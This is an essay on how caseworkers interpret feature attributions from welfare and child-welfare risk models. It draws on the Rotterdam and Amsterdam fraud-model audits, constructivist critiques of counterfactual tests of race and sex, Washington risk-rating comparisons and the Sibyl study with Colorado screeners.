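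They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides before an exam that the class will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A, and somebody explains that she wrote an original and thoughtful paper. This explanation is incomplete, because several students could have written such papers but only one could get an A. Mary got it because hers was the best paper and because the teacher had fixed the number of As. Similarly, if an office had a monthly quota of suspensions, the man's lateness would explain why the office picked him, but not why it had to pick somebody.

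Smart and Kasirzadeh give the invented example of a hiring model that prefers men for executive jobs. SHAP credits a man's ten years of leadership experience with +0.4 and a woman's seven years with +0.2, which looks reasonable. Auditors find that the model also deducts 0.1 per year for career gaps of more than six months. Of the female candidates, 40 percent have such gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10 percent of the men, whose gaps average one year. If the deduction covers the whole gap, women lose 0.10 on average and men 0.01. Smart and Kasirzadeh trace the difference to the expectation that women will look after children. The auditors also find that the model ignores where candidates live, which matters to anyone who has to stay close to a school. A list of attributions could not have shown this omission, because attribution software can credit only the fields in the file.

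The real case in Jacobs and Wallach's paper is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra-care programs. The programs were meant for the patients with the greatest needs, and the developers used cost as the measure of need. According to Jacobs and Wallach, models of this type predict a patient's future costs from past costs. Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied one, found that care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had worse access to care, so hospitals had spent less on them. At the same score, they were considerably sicker than white patients, and they made up only 18 percent of the patients the algorithm selected.

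A nurse might see on her screen that low past costs reduced a patient's score. This is correct about the model, but she could easily take it to mean that the patient is healthy. Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that an explanation of the model would show the role of cost but not the history of exclusion and underinvestment that kept it low. A nurse who knew that history would have grounds to doubt a low score for a sick patient.

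But the nurse's knowledge would not have repaired the algorithm, because cost was also the outcome that the model predicted. Low past spending may well have been an accurate sign of low future spending. The mismatch was between spending and need, so Obermeyer and colleagues recommended training the model on a better outcome. They found the $1,800 difference by comparing costs and illnesses across many patients, which the nurse could not have done at the bedside.

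Smart and Kasirzadeh concede that socio-structural explanations are not always useful and that producing a rigorous one takes sociological expertise. More seriously, they give no procedure for choosing between rival structural explanations. In the hospital case the data supported their explanation, but in the hiring case they stipulated what the auditors would find. A counselor who says that suspensions reflect society's contempt for the poor is offering a structural explanation, but she may be guessing as much as a colleague who says that the suspended don't want to work. Structural explanations also apply to populations and may not fit an individual case. Social structure can explain why women as a group have more career gaps, but a particular woman may have taken two years off to go sailing.

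### When the input is sex or race

One group of scholars thinks attributions are especially easy to misread when the input names a social category. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) sets out the usual test of whether race caused someone's worse treatment, which asks whether they would have been treated better if their race, and nothing else, had been different. A "what if" button that changes only the nationality field looks very similar. The button is a sound way to test the formula, but scholars dispute whether the result shows what difference being foreign makes.

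Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the usual test rests on a mistake about what race is. She objects that a name or a skin color is only a sign of the category. She thinks the earlier complaint, that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment, misses the point because researchers get around it by sending out identical applications with different names. As a constructivist, she thinks slavery, segregation, immigration law and other practices, rather than biology, created racial categories. Those practices gave the signs their significance and also shaped people's schooling, income and way of speaking. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy wore white makeup to see how New Yorkers would treat him as a white man. The makeup changed only the sign, since he would have lived a different life from birth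 if he had been white.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the argument to the causal diagrams that many fairness researchers use. Its example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants were admitted. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. The standard causal analysis treats sex as a cause of department choice, holds the department fixed and measures the remaining effect of sex. This requires modularity, the assumption that a researcher can change one link in the diagram without changing the others.

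Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex is modular in this way. They argue that if women and men applied to mathematics equally often, being a woman would mean something different from what it means now. On their view, the pattern of applications partly constitutes sex as a social status, just as hydrogen atoms partly constitute a water molecule rather than cause it. They contrast sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but she isn't acting on a social meaning, because earlobes have none. If schools and employers started to sort people by their earlobes, the trait would acquire a social meaning, and rejecting people for it would become a different kind of wrong.

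In an earlier paper, *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) reach a related conclusion. They compare two explanations that a lender might give Nora, whose mortgage application has failed. The first is that she would have received the loan with an income of $60,000 instead of $40,000, and the second is that she would have received it if she had not been Latina. Nobody can judge the second explanation without knowing what being Latina is and what else about Nora would change with it, even though it sounds as clear as the first. If race is a social position, changing it would also change much else about her. One could perhaps change race alone if it were a biological trait, but Kasirzadeh and Smart regard that view as scientifically outdated.

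Suppose a counselor's screen lists a career break and part-time contracts among the reasons for a jobseeker's score, but not her sex. The counselor may conclude that sex played no part. That conclusion is already risky because the listed inputs can correlate with sex. The constructivist adds that the career break and part-time work are part of what it means to be a woman in that labor market, so there may be no fact about how much of the score is due to sex alone, however good the statistics.

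This position makes it harder to explain the difference between an employer who refuses to hire women and one who asks for experience that fewer women have, because lacking that experience may itself be part of being a woman. A counselor needs to tell the two employers apart, since she might report the first and find training for a client who wants to work for the second. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a practice can act on sex without being wrongful, but they leave the question of when to a separate moral theory.

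### Breaking the category into parts

Other constructivists think researchers can still ask causal questions about race if they ask about parts of it. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements and propose two ways to study them. Researchers can vary a racial cue, such as a name, and see how decision-makers respond, or they can compare members of the same group who differ in one element that could be changed.

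The approach suits a counselor's work because she can't change a client's "foreign nationality" but can help with an unrecognized diploma, a weak language certificate or a permit that expires in four months. She probably also knows which of these causes trouble with local employers.

Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorsed dividing race into components but suspected that experiments of this kind manipulate the conditions under which people encounter and understand race, rather than race or its components. Kohler-Hausmann has a related worry that signs of race change how people read a person's other traits. If so, the components do not keep their meaning when a researcher separates them. An employer may likewise read a two-year gap as childcare on a woman's résumé and as prison on a man's.

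According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), most researchers in causal inference define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgment on whether race is a cause, because race often fails to meet the conditions for inferring one. The two main camps still disagree, but their differences matter less to someone reading attributions than their papers suggest. Sen and Wasow would study the elements of race one by one, and Kohler-Hausmann would ask what those elements constitute together. Neither approach gives the counselor a reason to read "foreign nationality +0.06" as the effect of being foreign.

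### The argument against reconstruction

These considerations can be put together into an argument that caseworkers cannot reconstruct an input's meaning from its attribution:

1. An attribution names a record.
2. What the record means depends on how officials produced it.
3. The record's weight in the model reflects a pattern across past cases.
4. A caseworker sees single cases and not that pattern.
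5. So her knowledge of cases cannot, by itself, tell her why the input carries weight.

The attributions on the screens described so far refer to records, partly because of how agencies design their files. If officials stored a reason with every suspension, the model could use "missed appointment", "late report" and "office error" as separate inputs, and the screen would show something closer to the man's circumstances. This would apply the bundle-of-sticks approach to a benefit record. For age, the record is already nearly the same as the fact, and the open question is mostly about the structure, such as how employers treat older applicants.

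An input's meaning depends on how it was produced. That is hard to dispute after the Universal Credit example, where a claimant's pay dates could double the recorded income, but how much it matters varies. If an agency suspended people for only one reason and never made mistakes, the count of suspensions would have a single meaning, clear to anyone who knew the rule.

The argument relies mainly on the fact that the weight depends on past cases, and invented figures show why. Two agencies each have 1,000 past jobseekers with one suspension. Each history has the same relation to long unemployment at both agencies, and among people without a suspension, 30 percent were still unemployed after a year. The strict office has no separate row because strictness only changes how many people fall in the other rows.

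| Reason for the suspension | Still unemployed after a year | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|---|
| illness | 60% | 400 people | 50 people |
| forgotten appointment | 40% | 300 people | 150 people |
| office error | 30% | 100 people | 100 people |
| short job, reported late | 20% | 200 people | 700 people |
| all suspended jobseekers | | 43% | 26% |

In agency A, 240 + 120 + 30 + 40 = 430 of the suspended people stayed unemployed. In agency B, 30 + 60 + 30 + 140 = 260 did. A model that uses only the count will therefore raise a man's score for a suspension in agency A and lower it in agency B, although illness, forgetfulness and short jobs work the same way in both. The man from the warehouse gets a higher score in agency A even though people with his history do better than those with no suspension. A counselor there who knew all four histories well still couldn't explain the sign on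 her screen unless she also knew how common each one was.

A real model uses other inputs alongside the count, and some may help. The employment agency's model also had inputs about the job center, so it could in principle give less weight to a suspension from a strict office, but the counselor can't tell from her list whether it does. The premise also fails for scores whose weights a committee chose by hand, because the counselor can look up the policy behind each weight.

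The claim that caseworkers see only single cases is the weakest of the four. A counselor who registers 300 people a year has met 6,000 after twenty years, and she talks to colleagues who have met thousands more. She sees a pattern, but it differs from the one in the training data. All her cases may come from one office, and she has little reason to notice that it is strict if everyone around her is equally strict. She also spends the most time with people who don't find work. In agency A, ill people make up 40 percent of those with a suspension at the start, but 56 percent (240 of 430) of those who remain after a year. A counselor who forms her impression from long-term clients will overestimate how often suspensions come from illness.

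So the argument holds for most trained models, with the weaker fourth premise that a caseworker sees a selected part of the pattern. This does not show that anyone else is better placed. The developer of agency A's model can calculate the 43 percent in a minute, but if the file stores only the count, he can't see the rows of the table and may not even suspect they exist.

### What caseworkers know and developers don't

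One reply to the argument is that caseworkers help make these records. A counselor knows that her office enters a suspension as soon as a letter goes unanswered, that the entry stays after an appeal, and that everyone reports seasonal jobs late in September. A benefits officer who has handled complaints about pay dates will suspect that a recorded monthly income of £2,000 is really £1,000. A developer who receives the data as a table doesn't have this knowledge.

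This reply is right about the rule. An experienced caseworker will often be the best available authority on how a record comes about, at least for her own office and the years she has worked there. The training data may predate her time there and may come from offices she has never visited.

A caseworker's general knowledge also helps somewhat with the circumstances behind an input. She knows what could lie behind a suspension, and she can ask the man at her desk which it was in his case. From his answer she learns what his suspension means, which is usually what she needs to decide how to help him. The answer doesn't explain why suspensions carry weight in the model, but it may give her a good reason to disregard the entry in his case.

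The reply does not address social structure, because someone can know how an office records lateness without knowing which groups are late more often and why. A counselor may know that the bus runs twice a day but never learn that most of the people suspended in her region live along its route. Smart and Kasirzadeh observe that when healthcare algorithms fail, a lack of socio-structural understanding is a consistent theme among users as well as designers.

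The agency could find out by combining what the developer and the counselors know. The developer could draw a few hundred old files that include a suspension and ask counselors from several offices to sort them by the reason for the suspension, using the case notes. This would give rough numbers for the rows of the table. The developer could then match the files to their outcomes to get the rate of long unemployment for each reason.

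## Audits of the variables in welfare models

Outsiders rarely get to examine the inputs to a welfare agency's model one by one, but the Dutch city of Rotterdam gave Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, its fraud model, the source code and descriptions of the inputs. The city also accidentally disclosed training data, though without the outcomes of the investigations.

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare, and every year the city checks whether some of them are still entitled to it. From 2017, it chose some of the people to check using a model built with help from the consulting firm Accenture. The model combined 500 small decision trees to turn 315 inputs into a score between 0 and 1. Each year, the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores, which could mean checking their bank statements or visiting their homes. The label "fraud" in the training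 data covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

Rotterdam's model prompted 22 percent of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, according to *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026). The city's evaluation found it only 50 percent better than picking people at random. An article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city stopped using the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results. The city then looked for a better model but concluded that it could not currently develop one that fitted its policy, according to *reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

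To test the inputs, Lighthouse Reports ran a "what if" query on everyone in the training data. For sex, it made two copies of the data, set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and compared the scores. It also compared the actual men with the actual women, whose records differ in many other ways. Some fields can't be changed alone because the record would contradict itself, for example by listing someone as childless but with two children. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 such dependencies and changed the linked fields together. It counted scores in the top tenth as high-risk.

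### Language

About twenty inputs concerned language. People on welfare in the Netherlands have to reach a certain level of Dutch or risk losing some or all of their benefit, though eight years of schooling in Dutch also meets the requirement. The model used whether someone had met this requirement and how many days had passed since the city imposed it. When Lighthouse Reports changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch.

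A caseworker could interpret "language requirement not met" in several ways. The person may have misunderstood a form and reported income late, which the city would record as a violation. They may have arrived recently, or grown up in Rotterdam and left school barely able to read. The city pointed out that some Dutch-born residents have low literacy, but it also concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migration background.

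A caseworker could not have recovered the meaning of one language input. It stored the language a person spoke as a number, with codes for 265 languages. Many people had the code 0, and the city admitted that it did not know what 0 meant. People with this code were overrepresented in the high-risk group.

The Dutch organization Algorithm Audit asked a committee of five, including an ombudsman, a city alderman and two academics, to judge seventeen of Rotterdam's variables. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) accepted six and rejected eleven. The committee rejected low literacy because it is a proxy for origin, but agreed that it can indicate a risk of mistakes in an application. Its decision also depended on the purpose of the re-examination, and it would have allowed more room for low literacy if the purpose had been to help people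 correct those mistakes.

### Sex and parenthood

Women in the training data scored about 0.01 higher than men on average. When Lighthouse Reports changed only the field for sex, the difference grew to almost 0.02, so other differences between women's and men's records must have partly offset the effect of that field. For example, women's records might show better Dutch.

For parenthood, the field itself explained much less of the difference. Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7, but setting the number of children to one for everyone produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from inputs correlated with being a parent, such as a past relationship. If the city had shown attributions, a caseworker might have seen a small number next to "children" and concluded that the model treated parents much like everyone else.

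The file recorded parenthood in several ways, including the number of children, the number of young adults in the household and the mother's age at her first childbirth. These variables could indicate that a household has more changes to report, because people on welfare must tell the city when their living situation or finances change. They could also reflect money trouble or investigators' past interest in mothers.

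van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue for the last of these. They trace the history of Dutch welfare and then look for its assumptions in the list of inputs that a city alderman published in 2021. European welfare states grew up around a male breadwinner and judged mothers by their moral conduct. In the 1970s, publicly funded Dutch research linked Surinamese and Antillean family life to single motherhood and reliance on welfare. When van Schie and colleagues find children, partners and language courses among the inputs, they see the same ideas at work. They conclude that the city regarded women with a migration background who had children young, and had many of them, as the greatest risk.

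The history plausibly explains why a city kept such detailed records on mothers, but the list of inputs doesn't fully support the conclusion. The list gives each input's importance relative to age, which is set at 100. Age at first childbirth is at 11.17 and being a woman is at 9.90. These numbers have no sign, so they measure how much the trees used an input but not whether, for example, having a child young raised or lowered the score. Lighthouse Reports' tests confirm the direction for women, for parents and for people with poor Dutch. For early motherhood, van Schie and colleagues seem to have assumed a direction that fits their account, and a caseworker could make the same mistake with a list of feature names.

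They also write that unequal treatment by race, class and gender often becomes normal within a policy field, and that civil servants then have trouble recognizing it. They do not test this claim on any civil servants. If they are right, long experience could make the structural layer of an input's meaning harder for caseworkers to see, which would weaken the case for relying on them.

In 2021, the city removed sex and several language inputs from the model but kept the number of children and the age at first childbirth. If only mothers have a value for age at first childbirth, as its definition suggests, the model could still have identified many women.

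### Comments and missed appointments

Some of the inputs came from caseworkers' opinions of the people they met. An article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund illustrates this with Sara, a single mother Lighthouse Reports created as a test case. Her caseworker notes that her clothing, makeup or hairstyle is unsuitable for a job application, and the note affects her fraud score.

El Aazani and colleagues rejected ratings of assertiveness and professional appearance as too subjective. They also ruled out the free-text fields because the city had converted each one to a yes-or-no value for whether a note was present, so "Always polite and on time" and "shouted at the receptionist" would have become the same input. The caseworker who wrote the note would be the most likely to misread such an entry on a screen, because she would remember what she had written and assume that the model had used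 it.

An empty field could also affect the score. Lighthouse Reports found that people with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude". The missing comments slightly raised the score of another test case it had constructed, a young migrant man. A caseworker who knew the model was using the blank could probably have explained it, since it is hard to comment on the attitude of someone you can barely talk to.

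El Aazani and colleagues accepted the number of missed appointments, the model's third most important input, because they reasoned that failing to turn up without notice shows that a resident is not cooperating enough. But people also miss appointments for other reasons, as the case of the man in hospital whose benefit was suspended showed. Van Schie and colleagues object that inputs recording legitimate reasons for missing appointments or work, such as illness or caring for a relative, also raised the score.

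### Age

Age mattered most: changing it could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. El Aazani and colleagues accepted age too, and most caseworkers could easily explain why young people might break the rules more often, perhaps because they move house a lot or take casual jobs.

The training data are a reason to distrust any such explanation. People under 27 make up about 7 percent of welfare recipients in Rotterdam, so a representative sample the size of the training data would have included about 880 of them, but the training data had only 52. Lighthouse Reports warns that a model with so few examples can easily pick up accidental patterns. The city had also chosen some past investigations by theme, and a theme could be all the young men on welfare in one neighborhood. A caseworker who saw "age: 24" at the top of a list could not have known any of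 this, however well she knew her young clients.

Lighthouse Reports did not have the outcomes of the investigations, so it could not check whether young people, women or parents in the training data had broken the rules more often. Even with the outcomes, a higher recorded rate could have reflected whom investigators had chosen to check. About half the people in the training data had some recorded violation, compared with 21 percent in a random sample of welfare recipients.

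### Which hazards explanations could have reduced

Staff in Rotterdam received no explanations of the model's decisions. Buszydlik and colleagues asked what such explanations could have achieved. They used a method from system safety, a field of engineering that treats accidents as failures to control a whole system rather than failures of a single part. They mapped who influenced whom in the city's welfare department and looked for control actions that could be missing, mistimed or unsafe. From these they identified five types of hazard and considered whether the best conceivable explanation could have reduced each one.

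| Hazard | What could go wrong | Could explanations have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | The model relies on uninformative, harmful or biased inputs | Very little, though they might prompt officials to think about the inputs |
| Misinterpreted results | Staff cannot recognize or correct the model's errors | Yes, in part |
| Weak transparency | People don't learn that a model selected them | No |
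| Unreliable complaints | People hesitate to complain or don't know how to argue against a score | Yes, in part |
| Imprecise feedback | The model selects people again after an investigation has cleared them | No |

Even where explanations could help, the number of inputs makes them hard to use. Staff could study how pairs of inputs interact, but 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs. Buszydlik and colleagues also tried counterfactual explanations, which list changes that would have led to a different result. One algorithm's explanations changed as many as 70 inputs for a single person. For complaints, the researchers see more promise in advice on things people can control, such as attending appointments.

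The remaining hazards need administrative remedies. To stop repeated investigations, someone has to check when the city last investigated a person. An explanation is also of limited use to someone who doesn't know that a model selected them. Buszydlik and colleagues could not establish whether officers knew how the city had chosen the people they re-examined.

The study is a desk analysis of possible failures, since the city declined an interview, and its authors accept that other analysts might map those failures differently. They may also underrate how much explanations could help with the first hazard. A caseworker who saw "comment on attitude: none" among the reasons for a score might object immediately, and the agency could then remove the input if it listened. The documents can't show whether caseworkers would notice and object.

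Buszydlik and colleagues argue that an interpretable model would not have removed the hazards either, because even a simple logistic regression would be unreadable with 315 inputs.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid both problems with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation using only fifteen inputs. These included previous benefits, the applicant's total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality, age and postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

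Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. Like Rotterdam's model, this type of model consists of many small decision trees, but in its basic form each tree uses only one input. Training cycles through the inputs many times, and the software adds up all the trees for an input to form a single curve. The model then has the form:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

The log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the risk score. The constant β₀ is the starting value, x₁ is the applicant's value for the first input, and f₁ is the curve for that input. An official finds out how much the number of addresses contributed by looking up the applicant's number on the curve for that input. The method can also add terms for pairs of inputs, which the official would read from a two-way table.

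In an invented example, an applicant's total starts at 0.1. Previous benefits add 0.3, several addresses add 0.4, savings subtract 0.2 and the other twelve inputs together subtract 0.3. The resulting total of 0.3 corresponds to a score of 0.57, just over the threshold. If a single address contributes zero, the same applicant with one address would have a total of −0.1 and a score of 0.48. The official can work this out without separate explanation software, and nobody has to choose between interventional and conditional values. She can also see the whole curve, so the sign of a contribution can't mislead her about the effect of a change.

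She would still need to know what the model compares the applicant with. A starting value of 0.1 corresponds to a score of 0.52, which is realistic because city staff had labeled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent. As with any interpretable model, the curve can't show why people with several addresses had more errors in their applications.

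### Why Amsterdam stopped

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It then ran the model on recent applications and had staff reinvestigate the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city wanted each group to have the same share of wrongly flagged people.

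The first model failed this test. According to the Lighthouse Reports analysis of Smart Check, it wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of Dutch applicants. It also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. But among the people it flagged, the model was wrong more often about Dutch applicants (39.6 percent) than about non-Dutch applicants (33.3 percent). Both results are possible because it flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants but only 35 percent of Dutch applicants.

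The model did not use nationality, so the difference must have come through other inputs. Each of the fifteen curves could be inspected, but a curve for the number of addresses doesn't show how many addresses migrants tend to have. The city had to compare results by group to find the problem.

Its developers then gave less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants whom staff had labeled as worth investigating and more to those whom staff had cleared. They did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap almost disappeared, and the city began a live pilot in 2023 that covered nearly 1,600 applications.

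In the pilot, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. In November 2023, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with such a biased algorithm. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

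Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which makes sense for a model trained mostly on suspicious cases. It found the reversal harder to explain, even though it had the model and the results for each group.

Returning to caseworkers did not remove the bias. The city tested its ordinary process and found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. These error rates all depend on what staff labelled as worth investigating, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation.

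When Smart Check flagged an application, it made clear which data had led to the label, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. An enforcement officer first checked whether the application needed investigation, and staff received training and instructions against relying too much on the model. The entry does not specify whether the officer saw all fifteen contributions, a shorter list or only the names of the inputs, so the pilot's results can't show whether a readable model helped staff catch its mistakes.

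The Amsterdam case is therefore a poor argument against interpretable models, because a black-box model trained on the same labels could have failed in the same way. But it shows that an agency that replaces post-hoc explanations with a model whose every term it can inspect may still not know whom the model will treat unfairly, or why.

### When caseworkers supply the ratings

In child welfare, many inputs are caseworkers' own ratings. The Washington Assessment of Risk Model is a form on which investigators rate a family on many factors, from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). More than thirty American states adopted it, and developers have built its ratings into newer algorithms. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compares the ratings with caseworkers' notes about the same families.

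The comparison uses data on 2,000 cases from the state of Washington. In an earlier project, researchers had read the notes and turned them into numerical codes. For example, they coded the severity of physical abuse from 1 (no marks) to 6 (permanent disability or death). The new analysis matched factors that appeared in both sources. It counted how often the notes described a risk but the form recorded none, and how often the notes explicitly described no risk but the form recorded a moderate or higher one.

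| Factor | Risk in the notes, none on the form | No risk in the notes, moderate or higher on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% | not reported |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's negative emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Caregiver doesn't recognize the problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Child unable to protect itself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

Each percentage is a share of the cases in which the notes did, or did not, describe that risk. The form was particularly likely to omit material hardship that the notes described. For a child's inability to protect itself, almost all the mismatches were cases in which the form recorded the risk but the notes did not. Perhaps caseworkers rated young children as helpless in general, but wrote in the notes that nothing currently threatened them.

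The same caseworker filled in the form and wrote the notes, and both could be right, so these figures are not error rates. In the study's example, a child has suffered sexual abuse and their caregiver is now protecting them. The form may show a high risk because of the abuse, while the notes record no continuing danger. An algorithm that uses only the form would lose that distinction, as would a screener who saw the rating in a list of reasons years later, unless she opened the notes.

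The study also used the ratings to predict the overall risk to the child. The parent's cooperation with the agency was the strongest predictor, and each additional point of risk on that rating multiplied the odds of a higher overall risk by about 1.5. But caseworkers also rate overall risk, so the result may reflect how they form their judgments more than which children come to harm.

A poor rating for cooperation could mean that a parent is hiding something, that she is afraid of losing her children, or that she and the caseworker disliked each other. The rating was strongly correlated with caseworkers' ratings of parenting skills and nurturance, which suggests that one bad impression may have affected several inputs. A model would then count the same impression several times, and a later caseworker could mistake the ratings for independent evidence.

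Experienced caseworkers might well suspect this, since they have filled in such forms and know how a difficult visit can affect the ratings. Or they might trust the ratings more because a colleague gave them. None of these audits or document studies had caseworkers interpret an attribution, so they can't show which reaction is more common or whether a Rotterdam caseworker would have recognized a language barrier behind an empty comment field.

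## Interviews and design studies with caseworkers

A few research teams have shown caseworkers a model's score with an explanation, or asked them to help design the explanation. The most detailed work comes from child welfare. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe a year of work with nineteen social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county, all of whom regularly screened reports of child abuse and neglect.

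In that county, a supervisor sends the most urgent reports straight to investigation. A team of screeners reviews the rest the next day and spends five to ten minutes on each. They use much of that time to list what they call risk factors and protective factors, which make abuse more or less likely. They then decide within a minute or two whether someone should investigate.

The county was introducing a model that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years and shows the estimate as a score from 1 to 20. The model is a LASSO regression, a linear model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The developers trained it on 461 inputs, including the ages of the child and parents, past referrals and court involvement. LASSO training sets the weights of many unhelpful inputs to zero. Because the model is so simple, its attributions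 should be among the easiest for caseworkers to understand.

### The score on its own

The researchers first split the nineteen screeners into three teams and gave each team seven to nine real past referrals, with a score but no explanation. One team said that a low score had surprised them but hadn't made them reconsider, and that they didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. Another team saw a high score and went back to the family's history to look for the reason.

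A second look is useful if the team has overlooked something. But people who search a long family history for the reason behind a high score will usually find a plausible one, whether or not the model used it.

When the researchers asked the screeners what else they would like to see, the screeners said they wanted to know why the model made its prediction and how much each factor mattered. They showed almost no interest in how the model worked beyond a broad outline. Zytek and colleagues distinguish an explanation's fidelity (how well it describes the model) from its accuracy (how well it holds in the real world), and conclude that the screeners mostly wanted accuracy about the case at hand. Their evidence is a bit thin, since it is mainly that the screeners asked for familiar language. If they are right, though, an attribution could not answer the screeners' questions about the child, because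 it only describes the model.

### Which display the screeners preferred

The team designed five displays and called the tool Sibyl:

- Case details: every input with a bar for its SHAP attribution, red if it raised the score and blue if it lowered it
- Sandbox: a form for changing up to four inputs to see the new score, and a list of what the score would be if each yes-or-no input were reversed
- Factor distributions: the usual input values among past children with a given score, and the percentage of those children whom the authorities removed from home
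- Factor importance: a ranking of the inputs for the model as a whole
- Similar cases: the histories of past children with similar input values

The screeners objected to the display of similar cases. They said their profession discourages judging a case by its resemblance to earlier ones, because this can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. The researchers left that display out of the tests. The score itself also comes from patterns in earlier cases, but the other displays make this less obvious.

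Thirteen of the screeners then tried the remaining four displays, as did twelve data scientists and social scientists with no screening experience. Each person received seven descriptions of possible abuse, along with the score and the displays. For each case, they decided whether to screen it in and answered questions about it. The table shows the share of cases in which each group marked each display as helpful, out of 73 completed by screeners and 75 by non-experts.

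| Display | Screeners | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Case details | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Factor distributions | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Factor importance | 0% | 0% |

The MIT news article *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021) reports that more than 90 percent of the screeners found the case details useful. But the figure counts cases, not screeners, so one enthusiastic screener could be counted up to seven times. The case details were also the page that opened first, because the screeners had liked them in the earlier interviews, and people with a few minutes per case may not read much further.

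People who knew nothing about child welfare found the list of attributions helpful just as often as professional case screeners did, so its helpfulness can't have depended much on knowing what the inputs stood for. But non-experts said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 percent of cases, compared with 15.6 percent for screeners. One non-expert had no idea what was going on in a case and deferred to the model completely.

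### What made the screeners trust a score

The screeners also explained in their own words what made them trust the model more or less, and the researchers sorted 53 of these answers into themes. Of the 41 answers given when trust was at least moderate, ten said that the score agreed with the screener's intuition, and three more said that the explanation did. Eight answers cited particular factors, such as earlier placements outside the home. Five cited the number of factors listed, for example that there were very few risk factors. Counting factors is a poor way to read attributions, because one factor with a large attribution can outweigh six with small ones.

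In three of the twelve answers given with little or no trust, screeners said that the model had ignored something important. In one of these, the screener thought the matter belonged with the police. Models usually lack this kind of case context, and a screener can supply it without understanding the attributions. In three other answers, screeners simply disagreed with the score.

Zytek and colleagues found that the screeners tended to discount the whole score when they thought it was wrong about a child. They did not use the explanations to correct the model entry by entry. Discounting the whole score may well be sensible for a team that has just discussed the case. But it means the study provides little evidence on whether a screener can spot one misleading input and allow for it.

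The test material also limited how the screeners could use their knowledge. To protect families, the researchers changed the names in real descriptions of past reports and paired them with input values that a separate program had generated to resemble the county's data. This is probably why one screener complained of discrepancies between the referral and the information in the tool. Screeners also couldn't look up the rest of a child's file to find out what an entry referred to.

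### Two puzzling blue bars

Some inputs moved the score in the opposite direction from what a screener would expect. Zewe reports an example from Alexandra Zytek, the lead author, in which three past referrals for abuse may lower a child's score because the average child in the database has had far more. A screener who sees this may stop trusting a model that is working correctly.

In a linear model, as in the subsidy example, an interventional attribution is the input's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose, with invented figures, that each past referral adds 0.4 to the score and that the average is five referrals. A child with three referrals gets an attribution of 0.4 × (3 − 5) = −0.8, shown as a blue bar. The bar is blue only because the child has fewer referrals than the comparison group's average, and a fourth referral would still raise the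 score by 0.4.

The other example is harder to interpret. A screener noticed that "2 parents have missing date-of-birth" had a large blue bar, "which I can't imagine is protective". The test version showed yes-or-no inputs as a description followed by True or False. If the value was False, then under the same formula, with False as 0 and True as 1, missing dates raise the score and this family's complete records lowered it. If the value was True, missing dates lower the score. A hurried reader could easily confuse the two cases.

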